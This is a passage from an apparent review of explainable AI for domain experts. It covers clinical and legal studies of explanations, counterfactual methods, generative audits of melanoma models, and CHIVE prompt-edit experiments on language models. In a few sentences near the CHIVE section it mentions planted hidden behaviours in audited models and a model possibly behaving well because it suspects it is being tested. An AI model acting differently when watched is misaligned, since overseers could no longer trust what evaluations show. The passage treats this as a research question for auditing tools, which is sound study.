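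Martens and colleagues did not test domain experts. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also aimed its written explanations at non-experts, and about three-quarters of respondents found them more comprehensible. The clinical evidence is more limited but similar. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated several explanations of a model that processes clinical text. They preferred charts that grouped the evidence by symptom and included a written summary over standard SHAP charts of individual words. The most common theme in their 20 comments was a preference for graphs and text together.

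*NEURON* (2026) reports that AI-written clinical accounts scored 0.79 for making sense, compared with 0.27 for SHAP. The accounts also covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution, so they left out little of importance. But coverage does not measure what an account adds, so an invented detail, such as the applicant's imaginary house, would not have lowered the score. A fixed template filled in with the model's own numbers would read less smoothly but could not add invented details.

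### How much detail, and when to show it

Experts in the same clinic can want different amounts of detail. One of the HIV clinicians wanted the risk divided into percentages for drug use, missed medication and homelessness, while another did not care which input got more weight. Half of the intensive-care staff that Rahman and colleagues interviewed asked for simple, concise and optional explanations. A sensible default is therefore to show a line or two, with the full list one click away.

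The designer must also decide whether to show that line every time. Always showing it gives the doctor a chance to notice a bad reason even when she agrees with the prediction, but reading it takes time. The two doctors who thought aloud in Bergomi and colleagues' study spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. At 17 seconds each, 20 alerts in a night would take nearly six minutes, and the doctor might soon stop reading. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study in which participants mostly ignored the explanations.

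An explanation shown only on request takes none of a doctor's time when they don't need it. One HIV clinician said they would open it if the software called a patient high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed with the software. Wu and colleagues report this as a general pattern among their participants. However, participants were predicting what they would do, since the mock-up showed three prepared patients and had no working model.

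The software could instead open the explanation automatically when its prediction differs from the doctor's opinion. For this to work, she must record her opinion before seeing the prediction. That takes time too, but it means she thinks about the patient first.

With both approaches, a doctor who makes the same mistake as the model will never look at the explanation that might have revealed it. When they disagree, she sees the explanation just as she is deciding whether to change her mind, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction could do the most harm then. Showing explanations only on disagreement makes most sense when the developers have already tested the model thoroughly for faults that doctors would share.

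Designers might also vary the display by seniority. Two of the intensive-care staff cited experience as a reason for needing explanations, and a senior nurse said that junior staff needed them more because they were still learning. Only three of the 14 participants had less than ten years' experience, so this partly reflects how senior staff see their juniors.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations, while a group who rarely examined such images lost the most accuracy. Junior clinicians may want explanations more, even though senior clinicians are better able to check them. But senior clinicians are not always more sceptical. In Bergomi and colleagues' small study, the more experienced doctors tended to agree with the AI more often.

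### Explanations in everyday work

Interviews about mock-ups leave out much of what happens at work. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a US hospital. The AI tools often contradicted a radiologist's first opinion without explanation. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements, and they had developed their own ways of questioning those results. Having time and a routine for questioning results seems to matter as much as what the tool displays.

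In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues showed intensive-care clinicians real patient cases with AI recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. But they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which suggests that each part needs its own explanation.

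In child welfare, screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with screeners to design *Sibyl*, a tool that displays how much each factor in a case contributed to the model's score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed workers who already used a risk score. The workers relied on details about the family that the model did not have, felt pressure from their organisation over how they used the score, and knew that it predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. A new screener would not learn about this difference from a list of factors, so the display should also state exactly what the score predicts.

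### When an explanation is trusted for the wrong reason

Most of the advice so far amounts to making explanations resemble the expert's thinking. A serious drawback is that experts may then trust an explanation because it matches their thinking, even when it misdescribes the model. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*.

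Participants saw chest X-rays and pictures of butterflies, each with a highlighted region that supposedly explained a model's answer. Some regions matched what an expert would look at, and others did not. Each explanation also had a faithfulness score. This was the share of slightly altered copies of the image for which the explanation's simple formula and the model gave about the same output. The scores were either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model.

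| Explanation | What it reveals about the model | Experts' trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful, matches expert knowledge | It uses the right part of the image | Higher |
| Faithful, does not match | It uses the wrong part | Lower |
| Unfaithful, matches | Almost nothing | Higher |
| Unfaithful, does not match | Almost nothing | Lower |

Experts were right to distinguish between the first two rows but wrong to distinguish between the last two, where the highlighted region gives almost no information about the model. People without the relevant knowledge tended to follow the faithfulness score instead, although not all of those results were statistically significant. Following that score alone is also a mistake, because it would lead them to recommend a model whose explanation accurately shows that it uses the wrong part of the image. A reader needs to check faithfulness before asking whether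 the reasons make sense.

The butterfly pictures helped to show that the effect came from knowledge rather than from being a doctor. Han and colleagues gave the students, but not the doctors, a short lesson in telling male monarch butterflies from females. On those pictures, the lesson was enough to make the students show the same bias as experts, while the doctors behaved like laypeople.

The study used invented models and extreme faithfulness scores, and participants decided whether to recommend a model, not how to treat a patient. Still, more realistic studies provide some evidence of the same tendency. Chanda and colleagues found that when clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if both had chosen the same signs (a correlation of 0.23). In Rahman and colleagues' study, 12 of the 14 intensive-care staff linked their trust to agreement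 with their own thinking.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanation methods that gave different main reasons for the same alert. Participants were not very concerned, provided the alert was correct. The study used only correct alerts. When an alert appears on a real ward, nobody knows yet whether it is correct, and a doctor who sees only one explanation cannot know that another method would have given different reasons.

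In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) recommend training experts to judge faithfulness, as do Han and colleagues. But Han and colleagues had already taught their participants to read the faithfulness score and displayed it with every explanation, and the experts still relied on their own knowledge. Longer training might work better, but neither paper reports a test of it.

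*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card that shows a doctor how far to rely on a particular SHAP chart. For each input, such as age, the card plots the SHAP values of similar patients and draws a line through them. If the points lie close to the line, the doctor can see roughly how age affects the prediction. In one example, the points could vary so widely that the chart could not be related to the model's behaviour. The card is more informative than a single score, but it gives a busy doctor another chart to interpret. A developer could instead make the same check beforehand and withhold any explanation that fails it, so that the doctor doesn't see explanations that look plausible but misrepresent the model.

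The other approach is to make the explanation part of the computation, as Chanda and colleagues did with signs and Kelly and colleagues did with questionnaire scores. A reason that an expert recognises is then more likely to be one the model used. The display can also include reasons the expert was not looking for. Kelly and colleagues' screen lists the evidence for and against each diagnosis side by side, so a psychologist who already suspects depression also sees which answers count against it.

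## Building counterfactuals and using them to test a model

A developer can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, whereas an attribution can misdescribe the model without anyone noticing. Counterfactuals are therefore useful for testing a model as well as for explaining one of its outputs. Choosing the change is difficult because countless other inputs would also give a different answer, and most of them are of no interest.

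### Finding the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out the standard method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs match the data. To build a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

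where x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the output they want, and d measures how far the changed input is from the real one. The first part is the prediction error, and λ sets how much it counts. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues also start it from several random inputs, because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer.

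The ward patient's score is 1.1, and the alert disappears once it drops below 0. If only one input changes, this can happen in three ways:

| Input | Now | Alert disappears below | Change | Typical spread on the ward | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 70 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Heart rate | 110 | about 73 | 36.7 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Lactate | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Each distance is the change divided by the median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues suggest. This is a measure of spread: half of all patients are within that distance of the ward's median. The spreads here are invented, like the rest of the example. Without the division, lactate would seem to need the smallest change, but only because of its units. In micromoles per litre, the same change would be 2,200.

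When several inputs change, the method adds up their distances, which favours counterfactuals that change few inputs. Squaring the distances first would spread the change over all three inputs. The nearest counterfactual would then be a patient aged just under 55, with a heart rate of about 100 and a lactate of about 3.6, which is harder to understand than a change to one number.

### What else a counterfactual needs

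A search for the nearest counterfactual can return an input that could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With a simple unweighted distance, the search returned race values of 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's earlier grade average was −1.6. Weighting the distances kept the grades within a sensible range.

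Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images, because tiny changes to the pixels can flip a network's output without changing anything a person would notice. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original, and that researchers needed a better description of what real images look like before they could rely on counterfactuals for images.

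Even when every value in a counterfactual is possible, the combination may be unlikely. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends that clinical counterfactuals respect physiology and preserve genuine correlations between measurements. A patient whose lactate fell to 1.8 would probably also have a lower heart rate. Changing lactate to 2.6 and heart rate to 96 would also switch off the alert, and seems more realistic than changing either alone. Its distance is 4.2, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would not select it, which is one reason to generate several alternatives.

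People also need counterfactuals that describe changes somebody could make. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, give the example of a self-driving car that crashes in the middle lane. It would have avoided the crash in either of the other lanes, but another vehicle was blocking the left one. Only the counterfactual with the car in the right lane describes something the car could have done, and people can tell this only by looking at the moments before the crash.

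Gajcin and Dusparic therefore search for a changed sequence of actions instead of a changed situation. They prefer sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly and as late as possible, and would still work if other drivers behaved differently. These aims conflict. For example, braking slightly at the last moment is a small change, but it may work only if the car behind also brakes. Their software keeps several sequences that balance these aims differently and lets the user choose.

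### Changing an input and treating a patient

The nearest counterfactual for the ward patient changes only the patient's age, to 42. This is useless to the doctor, who cannot change a patient's age, but a developer can learn from it that the software would send no alert for a 42-year-old with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110. Many doctors would want to see such a patient. The developer can look up past patients in their early forties with similar readings and check whether about half of them deteriorated, as the score implies. If many more did, the formula relies too heavily on age.

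The other two counterfactuals could badly mislead the doctor, who may find them more tempting. Typing 1.8 into the lactate field would switch off the alert without helping the patient. A drug that slowed the heart to 73 would also switch off the alert. But the heart may be beating fast to make up for lost blood, in which case the drug could make the patient worse while lowering the reported risk.

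Wachter and colleagues say their method uses no causal information and treats the inputs as independent. They accept that medical staff choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, which is much harder to build.

Some tests of fairness don't need a causal model. In the final version of the law school example, Wachter and colleagues give counterfactuals for five students. The counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. This shows that the predictions for the two black students depended on race, although it doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

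A counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The heart-rate counterfactual for the ward patient doesn't mention age, yet age affects every score. A developer who suspects a particular input should change it directly and hold the others fixed, instead of searching for a counterfactual. This test can still miss a model's reliance on something correlated with race, such as an address. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical comparisons are likely to be better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

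### Locating the cue behind a code warning

When engineers at Facebook submit a change to the company's code, models can warn them about possible problems. Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) generated counterfactuals for three such models in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*. One model predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether the engineer's test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether untrusted data could spread through the program.

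Their method blanks out a few words or symbols in the code and has a language model fill the gaps with something plausible. It then runs the warning model on the altered code. If the warning remains, the method tries larger sets of blanks. In one example, an engineer replaces a fast function with a slower general-purpose one and adds many other lines. The warning disappears if the code calls a third, simpler function instead of the slower one, so the engineer can start with the slower call and ignore the other lines.

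Cito and colleagues first showed three engineers about ten predictions each to find out what they wanted. Alterations scattered across a long piece of code confused the engineers, and they had no use for alterations that renamed something in one place but not elsewhere. Cito and colleagues considered altering only the newly added lines, which an engineer can most easily fix. They decided against it because the models also used the deleted lines and the surrounding code, so the restriction would have hidden some of the cues that a developer needs to find.

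They then tested the explanations on 30 predictions with three engineers and research scientists. The participants found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the warning was a true or false alarm in 26 cases. When an alarm was true, the counterfactual tended to point to code the participants already suspected, and one of them noted the risk of confirmation bias. When it was false, the counterfactual often changed something irrelevant.

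If a person can see that two versions of the code are equally fast, but the model warns about only one, the model must be wrong about one of them. Cito and colleagues conclude that the original warning was a false alarm, but it could also be right, and the model could have failed to warn about the altered version. The study did not compare the participants with people who saw only the warnings, so the participants might have judged many of them correctly without counterfactuals.

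The method also doesn't always find a counterfactual. In a separate comparison with experts' written reasons, Cito and colleagues sampled 30 code changes and kept only the 11 for which altering at most five words or symbols removed the warning. For ten of these, at least one of the top five counterfactuals largely matched the expert's reason.

### Auditing skin-lesion models with generated images

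A developer can't blank out "irregular pigment" in a photograph as easily as a word of code. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used image generators to audit five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. Two of the models came from smartphone apps, and a later version of a third was approved for use in Europe.

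For each photograph, a generator produced two altered versions of the same lesion, one that the model classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. DeGrave and colleagues trained the generators to make realistic images and to change only what affected the model's output. They removed pairs that had visible flaws or failed to change the classification.

Two dermatologists independently examined hundreds of pairs for each model and each of two image collections. Without knowing which image the model considered malignant, they chose the one in each pair that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The researchers then counted how often each difference appeared and whether it shifted the model's prediction toward malignant or benign.

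Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every model, and it usually made the model more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. But the models also responded to features of the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, fine grooves and a pink tint. One app wrongly classified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked grooves.

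The pink tint probably came from the lighting or the camera. To check whether it affected the models' predictions, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs without using the generators. Making the photographs pinker pushed one model towards "benign" and another towards "malignant", the same directions as in the generated pairs. The researchers could not check most of the other features this way, because they had no reliable means of adding, say, an irregular pigment pattern without altering something else.

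Saliency maps would probably have missed the tint because it covers the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues had a similar problem with blurred backgrounds. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, explains that saliency maps are poorly suited to dermatology because the relevant features can overlap and differ in texture and tone. The dermatologists found the tint without anyone telling them to look for it, which TCAV could not have done.

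However, dermatologists can report only what they notice and can describe. Nobody had planted known faults in the five models, so we cannot tell how many cues the audit missed. A generator may also change two features at once. Darker surrounding skin made the models more likely to predict melanoma, especially one trained only on images of light skin, but DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the models were responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

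Newer generators make more convincing images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. A realistic image can still mislead a developer if it contains changes that had no effect on the model. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, researchers altered images of bowel tumours to look more or less like a particular genetic type, and three independently built classifiers changed their predictions in the same direction. This agreement suggests the alterations resemble real signs of that type. A developer looking for faults should also keep the images on which the classifiers disagree, because a quirk of one model would not affect the others.

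### Editing prompts to explain a language model

A developer can test an explanation of a language model's behaviour by editing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour and runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour still occurs. A second AI scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about two dollars.

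In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, leaving the calculation unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

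| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed, to a and b | 3% |
| Only max changed, to a | about 17% |
| Only min changed, to offset | about 7% |
| Both names changed, to upper and lower | 57% |
| Comment added saying what each value does | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |

The mistake depended mainly on having two names that together suggest a range. The failed edits are part of the explanation because the last row rules out the rest of the script as the cause, which a developer would not have known from the renaming alone.

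The same method can check the reasons a model gives for its choices. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in one answer its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers, so the show's position mattered far more than its fame.

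### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test white-box tools. If a tool explains a behaviour well, its output should help someone predict which edits will change that behaviour. This is a kind of forward simulation, a test in which people use explanations to predict a model's output. Here, AI agents made the predictions instead of people.

The agent saw a conversation, a description of the behaviour and a proposed edit. It estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. In some conditions, the agent could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

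- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen word in plain English
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the patterns active at a chosen word

The table shows the results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so guessing would score about 0.5.

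| What the agent saw | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus on a second model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls and better instructions didn't change the result.

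The agents used the tools. Opus changed its answer on 8% to 16% of the edits, depending on the tool, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and the model looked up the goals of a streamer called xqc. The user had not mentioned xqc, and the model had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's output described the model as listing famous streamers, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make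 no difference. Without the tool, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

White-box tools have sometimes done better at finding planted behaviours, as with some models in *AuditBench*. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves ideas in the model's internal activity that are easy to notice because they appear nowhere in the prompt. When an ordinary prompt causes a mistake, the cause is already in the text the agent reads, among many other details.

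The test used only AI agents as predictors, so a human developer might get more from the tools or be misled more often. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read internal activity, because using a tool that changed it could come close to running the experiment. This excluded methods similar to the relevance patching that helped in *Pando*. They also selected behaviours with a clear cause that an edit could reveal, although the result was the same when they included less clear ones.

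A developer who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so they don't need to predict the result. White-box tools matter most for questions that no edit could settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues regard the failure on easier questions as a bad sign for such cases. That seems reasonable, though a tool that is poor at linking a word to a mistake could still detect an unspoken suspicion.

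They also used the experiments as training data to teach two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became about as good at this as Opus 4.8 was from reading the same conversations. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker AI predictors, but they often stated wrong details confidently, which misled the stronger ones.

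### When people have to learn from counterfactuals

Gajcin and Dusparic tested counterfactual sequences on 60 non-experts recruited online. They showed each participant ten crashes from a simulated motorway, along with explanations. Half the participants were told which of the car's earlier actions to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other half were told only which action to change. All participants then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how.

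| | Told what the car should have done | Told only which action to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the right action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The alternative actions made no significant difference to either result, but people who saw them rated the explanations as more useful and felt more confident that they understood the car's behaviour. Gajcin and Dusparic found this worrying because these people became more confident without getting better at the task.

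The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the counterfactuals were better than no explanation. It also tested whether people could learn general lessons from ten examples, whereas a developer investigating a crash would have the counterfactual for that crash and could run the simulation again with other changes. Gajcin and Dusparic hope to find out whether counterfactuals help experts with debugging.

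## Counterfactuals for domain experts and people affected by a decision

Developers use counterfactuals to learn how a model behaves. A loan officer and a loan applicant are concerned with a single decision, and they may need different counterfactuals. Suppose a bank's software would have approved an application if the applicant had been in his job for three years instead of one. This is useful to the loan officer, who can check the date or may know that the applicant did the same work for a sister company before that, but the applicant can only wait two years.

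| Use | What the reader wants to know | Changes worth showing | What the reader can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert checks the software's advice | Does the advice depend on something wrong or unimportant? | Any input that may be wrong or that the expert would weigh differently, even one nobody can change, such as age | Check the record, or give the advice less weight |
| An expert considers what would change the case | What could I do to improve the outcome? | Only changes that the expert can bring about and that would cause a better outcome | Treat, supervise or refer the person |
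| An affected person seeks a better decision | What could I do to get a different answer? | Only changes the person can make at a cost they would accept | Apply again, or have an error corrected |

The two lower rows are easy to confuse. Advice to close a credit card is useful to a loan applicant if doing so would get him the loan, even if it makes him no more likely to repay. But a doctor has no use for a change that lowers only the software's risk score, such as slowing the ward patient's heart in the earlier example. The two studies of professionals below concern checking advice, so they provide little evidence about using counterfactuals to choose a treatment.

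### Judges and a pretrial risk score

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting US state judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, the current charge and any missed court dates, to score the risks of a new arrest and of missing court from 1 to 6. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, which in the study ranged from A, the least restrictive, to F.

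The judges thought aloud about invented defendants whose details came largely from real cases in Iowa. They first made a decision using the ordinary report. They then saw the counterfactuals, which listed every change to a single fact that would alter the recommendation. Changes that would make the recommendation less restrictive were in one box, and those that would make it more restrictive were in another. Each judge considered four or five defendants in about an hour.

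All eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. When one judge saw a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two, he thought the defendant had now missed only one. The two boxes added to the confusion, because a defendant can't have both a shorter and a longer record than before. One judge asked whether the defendant was "the less one" or "the more one". Some judges changed their decisions because of these hypothetical facts. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained someone in a real court over a hypothetical conviction would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

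Once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions. After the first four interviews, the researchers wondered whether their instructions had caused this, so they gave the other four judges a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the counterfactuals correctly, but they too ignored them when deciding cases.

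### Why a case that did not happen can seem irrelevant

The judges' reaction makes sense if the question is whether to release the defendant in front of them. The counterfactual is evidence about the software's recommendation, not about the defendant. Suppose the software recommends D for a man who has missed two court dates, and would have recommended B if he had missed only one. If the judge knows that he missed one of those dates because he was in hospital, she has good reason to give the D less weight. But to reach that conclusion, she has to think briefly about the software instead of the defendant.

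Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training makes this harder. Lawyers often reason about what might have happened. In a negligence case, they ask whether the victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care. That question compares what someone did with what they could have done, whereas a criminal defendant can no longer change his record by the time of the hearing.

However, Yacoby and colleagues also mention discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about an employee of another race. A counterfactual explanation addresses a similar question about software. Judges might therefore find "Would the software recommend the same for someone with one missed court date?" more natural than a list of altered facts, though the study did not test this wording.

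The judges may also have ignored the counterfactuals because they gave the score little weight. Several said they relied mainly on the charge and the defendant's record, and one reported never looking at the recommendations when deciding cases in court. A judge who ignores a recommendation gains nothing from learning how easily it would change. But people tend to underestimate how much such advice affects them, and some of the judges described following it. One followed the tool's recommendation when it was at either extreme and looked at the individual facts when it was in the middle. Counterfactuals would be most useful to that judge for recommendations in the middle.

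One judge did suggest two uses for counterfactuals. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation from B all the way to E, this judge would question the tool. The judge might also use a counterfactual to decide what to ask the lawyers at a hearing. For example, if an old missed court date changed the recommendation, the judge could ask whether the defendant had since had treatment and turned his life around. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask about a particular change instead of giving them a long list of counterfactuals.

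The study had only eight participants, no real defendants and one way of displaying the counterfactuals. It also did not compare counterfactuals with any other type of explanation, so the judges might have ignored feature attributions too.

### Therapists assessing stroke patients

Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* reports a more encouraging result from seven therapists, who had 13 years' experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke care. Participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other body movements, such as leaning back. They answered, saw the AI's score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

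Everyone used two displays, with eight cases on each. One display had a chart of the three measurements with the highest SHAP values, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other had the same chart plus written counterfactuals, such as how much less the shoulder and elbow would have to move for the score to drop from 2 to 0. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in five of the eight on each display.

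They report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. According to their detailed counts, this figure is the net gain in correct decisions, 29 out of 136. People agreed less often with the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with a wrong AI score | 11 fewer times out of 35 (31%) | 28 fewer times out of 50 (56%) |
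| Agreed with a right AI score | 6 fewer times out of 21 (29%) | 4 fewer times out of 30 (13%) |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 5 out of 56 | 24 out of 80 |

The students became more selective, but the therapists rejected both right and wrong scores more often, at nearly the same rate, which looks more like general distrust. Their decisions still improved overall because the AI was wrong most of the time. At these rejection rates, counterfactuals would help therapists only if the AI were wrong in more than about 48% of cases. It would probably be wrong much less often in a clinic, since the same model scored 0.93 out of 1 for rating movement completion and 0.79 for rating compensation in ordinary testing. The study included only seven therapists, so a few different answers would change the 48% figure considerably.

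Lee and Chew also compared people's final answers with their initial ones. When the AI was wrong, therapists' performance fell by 8.6 points out of 100 after they saw its score and the chart, and by 2.8 points when they also had counterfactuals. For students, the drops were 18.0 and 14.0 points. By this measure, counterfactuals helped students much less than in the table, so some of the difference in the table may have existed before the students saw the AI's score.

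Therapists also took longer with the counterfactuals, spending an average of 70 seconds on each decision, compared with 49 seconds without them. The extra time or the extra text might have made people more careful, whatever the text contained. Average trust in the AI was 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with the counterfactuals. The lower figure is closer to the AI's actual success rate of 38%, but people who had only become warier of the AI would also have rated it lower.

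### What loan applicants would rather change

Participants in the remaining studies were not professionals using a model in their own field. Some imagined being the person affected by the decision, which at least resembles one of the three uses.

Developers usually look for the nearest counterfactual because they assume a smaller change is better. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this assumption on 20 online workers. Each worker read about 20 rejected loan applications and chose between two ways of getting each one approved. They chose the nearer counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases.

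Choosing at random would give 50%, so nearness did help predict people's choices. The figure also doesn't show how often people would pick the nearest counterfactual in general, because the researchers used only pairs in which the nearer option was the harder one by their own ranking of how hard each input is to change. That ranking predicted people's choices even less well, at 36.29%. One worker, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than borrowed less.

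Choudhury and colleagues divide each change by the input's range, not its typical spread, and multiply the result by a weight w for how hard the person finds that change:

distance = sum over inputs of w × |change| / range

In their data, incomes range from $10,000 to $500,000 and loans from $1,000 to $50,000. As a fraction of these ranges, earning $24,500 more is a change of 0.05, and borrowing $4,900 less is a change of 0.1. Without weights, the pay rise counts as the smaller change, though most people would find it far harder. If an applicant gives income a weight of 4 and the loan a weight of 1, the distances become 0.2 and 0.1, so borrowing less ranks first.

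In a follow-up, 41 people, many of them recruited through a university, took part in two interviews of about an hour each. The researchers derived a set of weights for each person from their choices in 25 loan scenarios in the first interview. In the second, each person chose between the counterfactual nearest by the ordinary measure and one nearer by their own weights. They picked the one based on their own weights 80.2% of the time.

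People also had limits on the changes they would accept. One person ruled out income increases above 20%, because that would mean changing jobs. Another rejected any option that needed a credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose discarding options that exceed a person's limits and then ranking the rest by that person's weights. This method correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but those choices came from the same study that had suggested it. Round numbers made no difference to people's preferences.

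Few applicants would answer 25 questions before seeing an explanation. Asking them which changes they could not make would be much quicker, and Choudhury and colleagues note that people can state their limits. The participants were imagining a loan application, so the study shows which changes they would prefer to attempt, but not whether they would succeed.

People don't seem to think in terms of minimal changes when they make up counterfactuals themselves. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to explain a model's mistakes about handwritten digits and simple drawings by altering the images. People made larger, more meaningful changes than software that generates counterfactuals, and their results looked more like typical examples of the other category.

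In *Unlocking Empowerment*, Bottesch, Terhorst and Förster asked 409 people to imagine using an app that predicts depression risk from phone data and answers about sleep, diet and social contact. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw either feature attributions or a counterfactual. Compared with the prediction alone, counterfactuals increased participants' intention to use such an app and their sense that users could understand and improve their own mental health. Feature attributions did not increase either. Neither type of explanation significantly increased participants' intention to act on the result, but they were judging an invented user's data and might have responded differently to their own.

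That sense of control could also be misplaced. If a counterfactual included better sleep, for example, the person's poor sleep might be a result of depression and not a cause.

### Ranges and categories

An ordinary counterfactual gives one exact value for each changed input, such as a living area of 92 square metres instead of 110 for a house. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 88 to 96 square metres, within which the model's output would still change in the same way. A range could suit people affected by a decision, who can rarely hit an exact target.

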